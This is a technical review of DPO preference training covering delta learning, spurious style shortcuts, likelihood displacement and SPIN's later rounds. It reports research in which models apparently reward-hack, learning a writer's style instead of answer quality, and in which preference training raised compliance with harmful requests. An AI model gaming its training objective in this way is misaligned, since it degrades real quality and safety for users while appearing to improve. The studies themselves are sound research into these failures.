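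Unlike in the weak pairs above, the chosen answers here came from a stronger model than Olmo 3, Qwen 3 32B. The case still meets the part of the first condition that says SFT doesn't help. The developers used this method partly because a judge needs answers from many different models to choose between, and few open reasoning models existed. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they added judge-labelled pairs and gained more from both kinds together. That fits with *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), in which single pairs of models gave much smaller gains than a dataset with many sources.

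The developers also tuned the number of pairs, because stopping early mattered. The later reinforcement learning stage gained more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested weak pairs on reasoning directly, by training Nemotron-8B on solutions to 16,500 mathematics problems. One set of pairs preferred a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking the answers. Another preferred correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, to its incorrect ones. DPO worked about equally well with both sets. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

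Lee and colleagues then kept the 3B model for the rejected solutions and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores kept rising. The paper recommends making the gap between the two models as large as possible. However, the quality of the chosen solutions rose along with the gap, so either could explain the improvement, as in the right-hand columns of Pan and colleagues' results.

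Another experiment varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions in a pair were correct. The same 4B model generated all of them, for the same 3,500 problems. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. Pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one did best, and pairs of two incorrect solutions did worst.

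Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the student learns is about the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That may be right, but when they preferred wrong solutions to right ones, they hadn't selected the wrong ones for better reasoning. Some of the gain could come from any DPO training on solutions of this kind, regardless of which solution in each pair is preferred. Training on pairs with the preferred solution chosen at random would have tested this.

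A model rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether it used the facts of the problem correctly and whether each step followed from the one before. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in any one quality gave a score on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 percentage points of the 60% reached with the full set. Selecting pairs by the difference in how well the steps followed from each other worked most reliably across tests.

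## When the model learns style and source instead of quality

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, anything that one model does more often than the other helps predict the label, whether or not it makes an answer better. A feature that predicts the label without making the answer better, such as length, bold text or a favourite opening phrase, is called spurious. DPO increases whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, as the test with bold headings showed, so a model can lower its loss by learning to write like the preferred model without learning to answer better.

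Curci and colleagues give a formula for how much one habit reveals in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Let *p*<sub>*c*</sub> be the share of chosen answers that have the habit and *p*<sub>*r*</sub> the share of rejected answers that have it. A guesser sees only whether each answer has the habit. The guesser picks the answer that has it, and tosses a coin when both or neither do. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

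$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

The absolute value covers habits that are more common among the rejected answers, for which the guesser picks the answer without the habit.

Suppose 90% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected answers use bullet points. We guess that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and flip a coin if both or neither have them. Only the chosen answer has bullet points in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs, where the guess is right. Only the rejected answer has them in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of pairs, where the guess is wrong. The other 26% are ties, and the coin flip gets half of those right, so overall accuracy is 72% + 13% = 85%.

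The formula also applies to correctness. If the model that writes the chosen answers is right 70% of the time and the one that writes the rejected answers is right 60% of the time, correctness predicts the label only 55% of the time. Checking every answer for correctness would therefore identify the chosen one far less often than looking for bullet points.

Because of this difference, learning only to reward bullet points can lower DPO's average loss from 0.693 to 0.27, while learning only to reward correct answers can lower it to 0.68. If the two properties are unrelated, the loss is lowest when bullet points add about 3.6 to an answer's implicit reward and correctness adds 0.44. At that point, a typical pair in which only the chosen answer has bullet points has a training weight of about 0.03, down from 0.5 at the start, so it contributes little to what the model learns about correctness.

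Small habits also predict the label better together than alone. If ten unrelated habits each appear in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, any one of them predicts the label 60% of the time. Picking the answer with more of them is correct 81% of the time.

### Why more data does not help

A larger dataset reduces the effect of random label errors, but it doesn't change *p*<sub>*c*</sub> and *p*<sub>*r*</sub>, because they depend on the two models that write the answers. Training on more prompts therefore reinforces the same preference about bullet points.

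Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for a simplified language model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. In the first training step, the weight on each feature changes in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected answers. In the example above, that difference is 0.7 for bullet points and 0.1 for correctness, so the first step moves the model seven times as far towards bullet points as towards correctness. Further training doesn't undo this, because even with unlimited data, the weight on a spurious feature that minimises the training loss is generally not zero. A feature can gain weight even when its average difference is zero, if it tends to vary with quality from pair to pair.

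Moya and colleagues then split the trained model's error in use into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of pairs and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from a change between training and use in what the feature indicates. If bullet points went with better answers in training but don't for users' questions, the model still prefers them, however many pairs it was trained on. The proof uses an approximation that holds only while reward margins are small, so it describes early training better than late training.

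A developer who compares only averages over a whole dataset can also miss the problem. Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems, where 90% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers use bullet points, and the other half are casual questions, where 20% of chosen and 90% of rejected answers do. Overall, 55% of the answers on each side have bullet points, and the formula gives an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. Within each half, it gives 85%. The prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can learn to use bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in conversation. Curci and colleagues make this point with markers such as the box that some models draw around a final result, which appears almost only in mathematics.

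Quality, by contrast, varies from pair to pair. Lee and colleagues distinguish the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality between two particular answers, and point out that the quality gap can vary enormously across pairs from the same two models. A writer's consistent habit can therefore match a source label more closely than quality does.

### One pair of models against many

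Curci and colleagues measured the damage with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. A language model had ranked the dataset's answers, which came from many models. They kept the prompts, replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models and always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. Before DPO, OLMo 2 1B after SFT averaged 38.75 on four benchmarks. The table shows how DPO changed that average and how often the chosen answer was the longer one.

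| Pairs | Change in average score | Chosen answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |

The five single pairs averaged −0.14. Length can't be the main reason, because the OLMo pairs had almost no length gap and were among the worst, while the Qwen pairs, whose chosen answers were typically about 500 characters longer, did best of the five. The loss also divided log-probabilities by length, which weakens the incentive to write longer answers.

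The result mostly held for other students. Six more models all did better with the judged dataset than with Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, and that pair made three of them worse. But Mistral-7B gained 0.80 points from another pair, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, and only 0.52 from the judged data, so the paper's claim that single pairs consistently do worse is a little too strong.

During training, reward accuracy was about 27% higher on the single pairs than on the judged data, even though the benchmark results were worse. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, where the model scores well on its training objective without improving at the task. Their interpretation depends on both datasets having the same underlying quality gap, which replacing all the answers doesn't guarantee. Still, if a wider quality gap had made the single pairs easier to order, the benchmark scores would probably have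 been better.

These results look hard to reconcile with the six-point gain that Geng and colleagues got from a single pair of small Qwen models. The data may explain some of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answers were slightly longer than the chosen ones, so a model could not succeed just by favoring longer answers. Curci and colleagues also generated answers with very little randomness, which probably made each model's habits more regular. Single model pairs were also sensitive to the learning rate. A rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> often did serious damage, and the best results frequently came at a tenth of that.

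### Testing whether style gives the label away

Curci and colleagues tested directly for shortcuts by checking whether a simple style classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected answers from formatting alone. They reduced each GSM8K answer to eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists, a boxed result or the four hash signs that mark the final answer in that dataset. They left out length because they had measured it separately.

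The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. The second pair was picked to show how extreme the problem can get. Its formatting alone separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly, so a student could have satisfied every label without doing any arithmetic.

The test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the student used it. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the features and retrain, because the relevant ones differ between domains and nobody can list them all in advance. The test can also mislead if the classifier is given whole answers, because it may then separate the two sides by quality, which is what the developer wants the student to learn. In safety data, for instance, a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful reply, and the training is meant to teach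 that difference. Restricting the classifier to features that shouldn't matter avoids mistaking quality for a shortcut.

Removing a few of these features wouldn't hide the writer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. The classifiers were right 97.1% of the time with five commercial chatbots, where guessing gives 20%, and 96.3% of the time with four open models. Accuracy was still 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words of each answer lowered it only to 88.9%, so a large part of the signal is in word choice.

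Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. For two sizes of Qwen 2.5, accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a reason to take both answers in a pair from the same family, as delta learning does, although the results above show that this isn't always enough.

### Adding more writers

If the problem comes from habits specific to particular models, using more models should help even without a judge. The formula then uses the average gap over all pairs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel unless the habit correlates with quality across the whole pool, as when stronger models tend to write longer answers.

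Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. They paired answers from different tiers and marked the one from the higher tier as preferred. The table compares the average change over seven benchmarks for four student models.

| Student | Average of single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Many models with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
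| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more models to write the answers helped three of the four students, mostly on instruction following, but closed only part of the gap. The design may explain why. Three of the nine models wrote only chosen answers and three wrote only rejected ones, so a student that could identify both writers could still order every pair correctly. The extra models made this harder to learn because no single habit marked one side, but the writer still predicted the label. Labelling the pairs with a judge weakens that link, because the judge sometimes picks the weaker model's answer.

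### Safety training with eleven models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to recommend the opposite. They found that a model learns safety best from pairs in which it wrote both answers.

They took six pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters and put each through SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They then made preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in several ways, using answers from up to eleven models: the six they were training, four larger open models and GPT-4o. After DPO, they gave each of the six models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies that got a 5, the most harmful rating.

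| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answer over own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o over own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Six models, ranked by a reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
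| Eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs, ranked by people | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Two own answers, ranked by a reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

With 100 requests per figure, a difference of a few points for one student means little, but the large differences recur across all six.

Average scores on general benchmarks did not reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues made pairs from UltraFeedback prompts in the same ways, each student's average over five tests stayed within about two points whichever pairs it trained on. But these averages can hide opposite changes. Mistral v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA when it trained with GPT-4o's answers chosen over its own, compared with 47% and 39% when it trained on the original pairs.

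On the pairs that gave the worst results, those with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly when the student wrote both answers. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all the students and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate have weak or contradictory labels, and that very easy ones let the student rely on style.

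They also tried to remove specific shortcuts from the pairs in which the dataset answer was preferred. One student's success rate went from 51% to 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers. With 100 requests, none of these changes can be clearly distinguished from chance. This fits with Sun and colleagues' finding that writers remain recognisable after such corrections.

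### A shared writer or a better label

The most successful pairs differ from the least successful in two ways. Their answers both come from the student, and a reward model has ranked them for safety. The results for the other pairs help to separate the effects of these two differences.

The two mixed pools and the original pairs ranked by people combine different writers with labels based on the answers themselves. Their attack success rates average 22% to 28%, roughly half those of the pairs labelled by source. Making the student the only writer lowers the average further, to 14%. Most of the improvement therefore comes with the judged label and a smaller part with the shared writer. The smaller part is less certain because it depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also list a measure that counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and on it the student's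 own answers did worse, averaging 54% against 36% for the eleven-model pool. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since a reply can be harmless without such a phrase.

Having a judge label the pairs also adds information about safety, as well as weakening the link between who wrote an answer and how it is labeled. For the dataset answers, missing safety information may be a large part of the problem. People had picked each one as the better of two answers, but it could still be unsafe, and if the student's own answer was a refusal, the pair could have trained the student to comply. This explains less of the problem with GPT-4o, which presumably refused most of the harmful requests. Its answers were probably the safer ones in most pairs, so the labels would mostly have been right, yet the students still ended up complying with more than half of the requests. The students seem to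 have learned from the wrong differences between answers, more than from wrong labels.

The cleanest test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the labels, which Huang and Goyal (2025) did for ordinary chat in *DCRM*. They collected answers from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and labelled the same pairs twice, once by always choosing Gemma's answer and once with a reward model. They also made pairs from a single model by taking the best and worst of five answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

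| Writers | Label | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 13.26 | 10.31 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| Mistral only | Reward model | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| Gemma only | Reward model | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| The student only | Reward model | 22.36 | 22.80 |

Changing only the label raised the win rate by about one point for Llama 2 and by almost ten for Llama 3.2. With the source label, the students also fell below their starting point on six of eight measures across three chat benchmarks. When a reward model ranked the answers, using one outside model to generate them instead of two added one to two points for Llama 2. For Llama 3.2, it added 4.6 points with Gemma and took away 0.6 with Mistral. Both the label and the use of a single model can therefore matter, and which matters more depends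 on the student. Llama 2 gained most when it generated the answers itself, while Llama 3.2 did slightly better with Gemma's answers than with its own.

The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of the mixed pairs. A trait found only in Gemma's answers therefore predicts the preferred answer about 70% of the time when the reward model labels the pairs, and every time when they are labeled by source. Labeling by source also reverses the reward model's ranking in the other 30% of pairs, which could account for part of the harm.

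To see what the students had learned, Huang and Goyal had a model name the three most prominent differences between answers, and counted how many were real improvements, such as greater helpfulness or accuracy. In the training pairs, the share of real improvements was similar for both kinds of labels, at 40% with the reward model's labels and 36% with the source labels. When they compared Llama 3.2's answers before and after training, the share was 34% with the reward model's labels and 23% with the source labels. Llama had evidently learned more of the irrelevant differences from the source labels. For example, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and this difference showed up in the trained students' answers.

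### One writer or many

Curci and colleagues recommend using more models and Wang and colleagues recommend using one, but both approaches make it harder to predict the label from which model wrote the answer. If one model writes both answers, its habits are equally common in both before ranking. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were right only 50% to 60% of the time when distinguishing texts that the same model had written under different sampling settings. Ranking can still make some features more common in the chosen answers, but only features that the judge favours. If many models write answers and each model's answers can be chosen or rejected, their habits partly cancel out. The worst case is two models with fixed roles, where one always writes the chosen answer and the other always writes the rejected one, because the writer then predicts the label in every pair.

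The studies also measured different things. The students could already refuse, so ranking their own answers was enough to make them refuse more consistently. Curci and colleagues tested instruction following, mathematics and code, where another model's answer may contain something the student rarely or never produces. A developer who needs to teach such a skill has good reason to use outside answers, preferably with every source supplying both chosen and rejected answers. The model's own answers seem safer when the goal is to change how often it does something it can already do.

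### Dataset answers over own answers

SPIN's pairs also come from two sources with fixed roles, since the chosen response is always from the dataset and the rejected one is always from the student. But the student has already been through SFT on the same dataset, so it should have picked up much of the dataset's style.

There is indirect evidence for this. Sun and colleagues could distinguish two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 96.5% of the time. After SFT on the same UltraChat dialogues, this fell to 59.8%. The experiment compared the two fine-tuned models with each other rather than with the dataset, but they presumably became more alike by moving towards the same dialogues. SFT on different sources has the opposite effect. When Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier told the copies apart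 98.9% of the time. If SFT uses one dataset and the preference pairs come from another, it could therefore still be obvious which answer the model wrote.

SFT on the right dataset doesn't guarantee that DPO will work either. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their student models on examples from the same two datasets, yet training on pairs that preferred the dataset answer still led to the highest average attack success. The outcome depends on how much of the difference remaining after SFT is a difference in quality, and Sun and van der Schaar expected that share to shrink.

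Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how often the rejected answer was correct in two experiments. They first trained Llama 3 models on texts containing new facts, then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer to the same question as the rejected one. A language model judged about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct in QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles, and 85.2% in AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time. In most pairs, therefore, DPO was lowering the probability of a correct answer because of how the model had worded it.

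On AToKE, this reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. On QuALITY, accuracy fell from 56.2% to at most 52.8% with a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and lower rates only kept it near the starting point.

Removing the pairs with correct rejected answers was not enough. On QuALITY, DPO on the remaining pairs, where the model's own answer was wrong and the label therefore right, reached 56.5%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The two answers in each of those pairs still differed consistently in style as well as in correctness. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore kept the pairs with correct rejected answers but reversed their order, so that their style difference pushed the model in the opposite direction. They weighted the reversed pairs so that the two effects cancel at the start of training. For example, if two pairs in five have a wrong rejected answer, each of the three reversed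 pairs gets a weight of 2/3, because 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This assumes that the style difference is about the same in every pair.

With the reversed pairs, accuracy rose to 98.2% on AToKE and 59.2% on QuALITY. The QuALITY figure is from the best checkpoint of one run, and the best checkpoints of three runs averaged 58.6%. The AToKE result comes from a single run, and GPT-5 mini both sorted the pairs and graded the final answers. Even so, plain DPO on the same questions and answers had made the model much worse, which is strong evidence that style differences caused the decline.

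Moya and colleagues propose a related remedy called tie training, in which the developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in style and labels them at random. As with CREAM's loss at an agreement of 0.5, the loss on these pairs is lowest when the reward margin is zero, so any reward for a habit raises it. In their tests on large language models, tie training reduced reliance on spurious features without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. A person or model must first judge that the two answers in each pair are equally good.

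Correcting for length alone gave a smaller benefit. On QuALITY, a model trained with a version of DPO that compares the same number of tokens from both answers reached 57.3%, about one point above the starting model. This model replied with little more than the letter of its answer. The one trained with reversed pairs wrote about 200 words and first recalled the relevant parts of the text.

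## When good answers become less likely and later rounds stop helping

DPO can lower its loss without making the chosen answer more likely. Take the pair from the earlier example, with beta at 0.1 and starting log-probabilities of −50 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one. Suppose training moves them to −53 and −60, which makes the model about twenty times less likely to give the chosen answer. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 and 0.1 × (−20) = −2.0, so the margin is 1.7 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.168. This is lower than the 0.403 in the earlier example, where the chosen answer became more likely.

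During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that observed it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on held-out test pairs as well as in training.

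A drop of 3 in log-probability is small for a long answer. Spread over 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each token by about 3%, and the model had almost no chance of producing that exact text anyway. The harm depends on which other answers become more likely in the same update. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

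### Where the probability goes

To see where the lost probability went, Razin and colleagues studied one-word answers to prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained each model with SFT to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected word. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

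| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, another spelling of no |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, yeah, other spellings of no |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of sure |

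When the two words had opposite meanings, the displacement was harmless. When they meant nearly the same thing, the opposite answer gained.

Good answers can become less likely because of how a language model scores the next word. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and has a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. DPO on one pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, which raises the score of any word whose vector points in that direction.

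A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how "Yes" can become the most likely answer when "No" is preferred and "Never", a more emphatic no, is rejected. Suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Yes" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (1.5, 1). Moving the hidden vector by "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, −1), changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Never" by −1.75. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", three such steps change them to 0.30, 0.70 and 0.0004. The DPO loss has improved because "No" is now about 700 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model mostly answers "Yes".

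Longer answers add a second mechanism, the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from all other outputs to the most probable one. A training step against one word lowers its score and raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if a word in the rejected answer has a probability of 1% and the alternatives at that position have 90%, 5% and 4%, one step of size 1 against the rejected word raises the 90% alternative to 96% and roughly halves the other two. While the two answers share the same text, the upward push on the chosen word cancels this effect. Once they diverge, only the downward push acts on the rejected answer's words, and the effect can spread to the chosen answer through shared parameters.

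*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model, trained on human comparisons. Both the preferred and rejected answers lost probability, the model's most confident outputs gained, and texts that were already unlikely lost the most. A model's own fresh answers should be less risky because they consist mostly of likely words. But they become unlikely as training lowers their probability, and answers from an earlier round may already be unlikely when a new round starts.

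### Why similar answers make it worse

Several groups had already blamed pairs of similar answers, though, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, they measured similarity in different ways. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from their theory. If *S*<sub>*w*</sub> is the sum of the model's hidden vectors along the chosen answer and *S*<sub>*l*</sub> the same sum for the rejected one, the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) is

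$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much training against the rejected answer lowers the likelihood of the chosen one, and the second estimates how much training toward the chosen answer raises it.

Razin and colleagues tested the score by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each taken from a different part of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in the sets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. Because the inner products are nearly always positive, a rejected answer raises the score just by being long. The researchers therefore corrected for length before using the score to filter data.

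That filter mattered most in an experiment that used DPO solely to make two models refuse unsafe requests, which both already did most of the time. Each model generated two answers to each request. A judge marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like preferring "No" over "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

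Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop and raised refusals. The pairs kept usually had one refusal and one harmful reply. Adding an SFT loss term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

This seems to contradict the safety results in *More is Less*, where the safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers ranked by a reward model. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. The students in that paper came straight from SFT and may have produced many more pairs in which only one answer was safe. As a model improves, its answers become more alike, so a method that helped in an early round can do harm in a later one. Likelihood displacement is also consistent with the delta learning result in which two strong Qwen models supplied both answers and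 the student became less likely to produce either.

Displacement often does little damage on chat benchmarks, because many answers to a question are acceptable. Math problems have fewer acceptable answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four papers that found DPO tends to lower math scores.

### A lower loss with the wrong answer still ahead

Even if the chosen answer gains probability, training can end in what Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call an "undesirable solution space". Models in this space favour the chosen answer more than the reference model does but still give the rejected answer a higher probability. The earlier example ended this way, with the chosen answer at −48 and the rejected answer at −45.

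How easily this happens depends on the reference model. Write δ<sub>ref</sub> for the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model minus the rejected answer's, and Δ*r* for the true difference in reward. The best model under reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a log-probability difference of δ<sub>ref</sub> + Δ*r*/β. It prefers the chosen answer only if

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

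In the example, δ<sub>ref</sub> is −10 and beta is 0.1, so Δ*r* has to exceed 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means at least 73% of people must prefer the chosen answer. If only 67% do, the best model still gives the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and reinforcement learning optimize different objectives whenever the condition fails seems too strong. If the labels reflect how often people disagree, both methods have the same optimal model, even if it ranks the answers in the wrong order. They differ when each pair has one fixed label, because DPO then keeps widening the margin, while the reinforcement learning objective has a definite stopping point.

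The practical worry is better founded. By the time the two answers in the example are equally likely, the margin is 1 and the pair's training weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. If δ<sub>ref</sub> were −50, which can easily happen when the chosen answer is much longer, the margin would be 5 and the weight 0.007, so training on the pair would nearly stop before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one.

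Their remedy requires a larger margin for answers that the reference model finds unlikely:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

where *m* is the usual reward margin and γ sets the strength. Taken literally, the formula is awkward for long texts, since at a log-probability of −50 the fraction is already about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the gap was larger, 32.6% to 28.9%.

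### Falling rewards in SPIN

Both problems can affect SPIN's pairs, because each round is supposed to bring the model's own answers closer to the dataset answers. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *More is Less*, tracked the implicit rewards during SPIN's first round. The rewards of the dataset answers fell. The margin still grew, as intended, but only because the rewards of the model's own answers fell faster.

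The model's own answers must become less likely on average, because they are samples from the reference model and any model that moves away from the reference assigns such samples lower average log-probability. This result holds only for samples that represent the reference model, and dataset answers may not. In an ideal SPIN round with beta at 1 or more, dataset answers gain probability on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that extends the result to the chosen answer and concludes that DPO inevitably makes it less likely, but this doesn't follow when the chosen answer comes from a dataset.

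With a small beta, dataset answers can lose probability even in theory. In the earlier two-answer example with beta at 0.1, an ideal round nearly eliminates the second answer, even though it is the dataset answer a fifth of the time. The average log-probability of the dataset answers therefore falls by about 2.1. Real rounds stop far short of this point, so overshooting probably isn't the main cause in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But because overshooting can also make rewards fall, falling rewards alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

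*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by much the same team as *SPACE*, compared rewards with log-probabilities in SPIN's second round. In nearly half of the pairs, the dataset answer had the higher reward but the lower log-probability. The paper calls this a misalignment between training and generation, since a model generates text according to its probabilities, not its rewards.

If the model matched the dataset perfectly, the two answers in each pair would come from the same distribution and the dataset answer would be the less likely one half the time, so a share of nearly half is less alarming than it sounds. The average log-probabilities are more informative, because they would be equal if the distributions matched. Dataset answers had a higher average than the model's own answers in the first round, but a lower one in the second and third. Some of that gap could come from length, since longer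 texts have lower log-probabilities.

### Does the training signal disappear?

Both papers offer another explanation for trouble in later rounds. They argue that as the model's own answers approach the dataset answers, SPIN's loss becomes constant, so any model minimises it and training can drift anywhere.

This is correct for two identical answers. Their rewards are equal whatever the model does, so the margin is always zero, the loss is always 0.693 and the pair has no effect. But a model that has learned the dataset's distribution produces a new draw from that distribution for each prompt, and unless the answers are very short, the draw will almost never be identical to the dataset's answer.

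With different draws, the expected loss is not constant. Suppose that the dataset and the model both give two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The draws are identical in 68% of pairs. In another 16% the first answer comes from the dataset and the second from the model, and in the last 16% it is the other way round. If training moves the margin between the two answers to *m*, the expected loss is

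$$0.68\times 0.693 + 0.16\,\big(\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big)$$

The loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.73 at a margin of 1 and 0.97 at a margin of 3, so moving the margin away from 0 in either direction increases it.

The same holds for any number of possible answers (Chen and colleagues, Theorem 5.2). When the distributions match, the average margin is zero for any model. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss such as ℓ is then at least ℓ(0), which is the current model's loss.

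An error in *SPACE* may have made the claim look more general than it is. The paper gives SPIN's loss as ℓ(*r*<sub>data</sub>) − ℓ(*r*<sub>own</sub>), but SPIN applies ℓ to the difference, ℓ(*r*<sub>data</sub> − *r*<sub>own</sub>). When the two distributions match, the version in *SPACE* would average zero for every model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives the correct loss but repeats the conclusion.

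Later rounds still become unreliable, because training minimizes the loss on a sample rather than the expected loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, in a single training step, DPO raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the current model implies. At the start of a SPIN round, the implied rate is one half. Once the model's distribution matches that of the supervised data, the true rate is also one half, and any departure from it in the data is due to chance.

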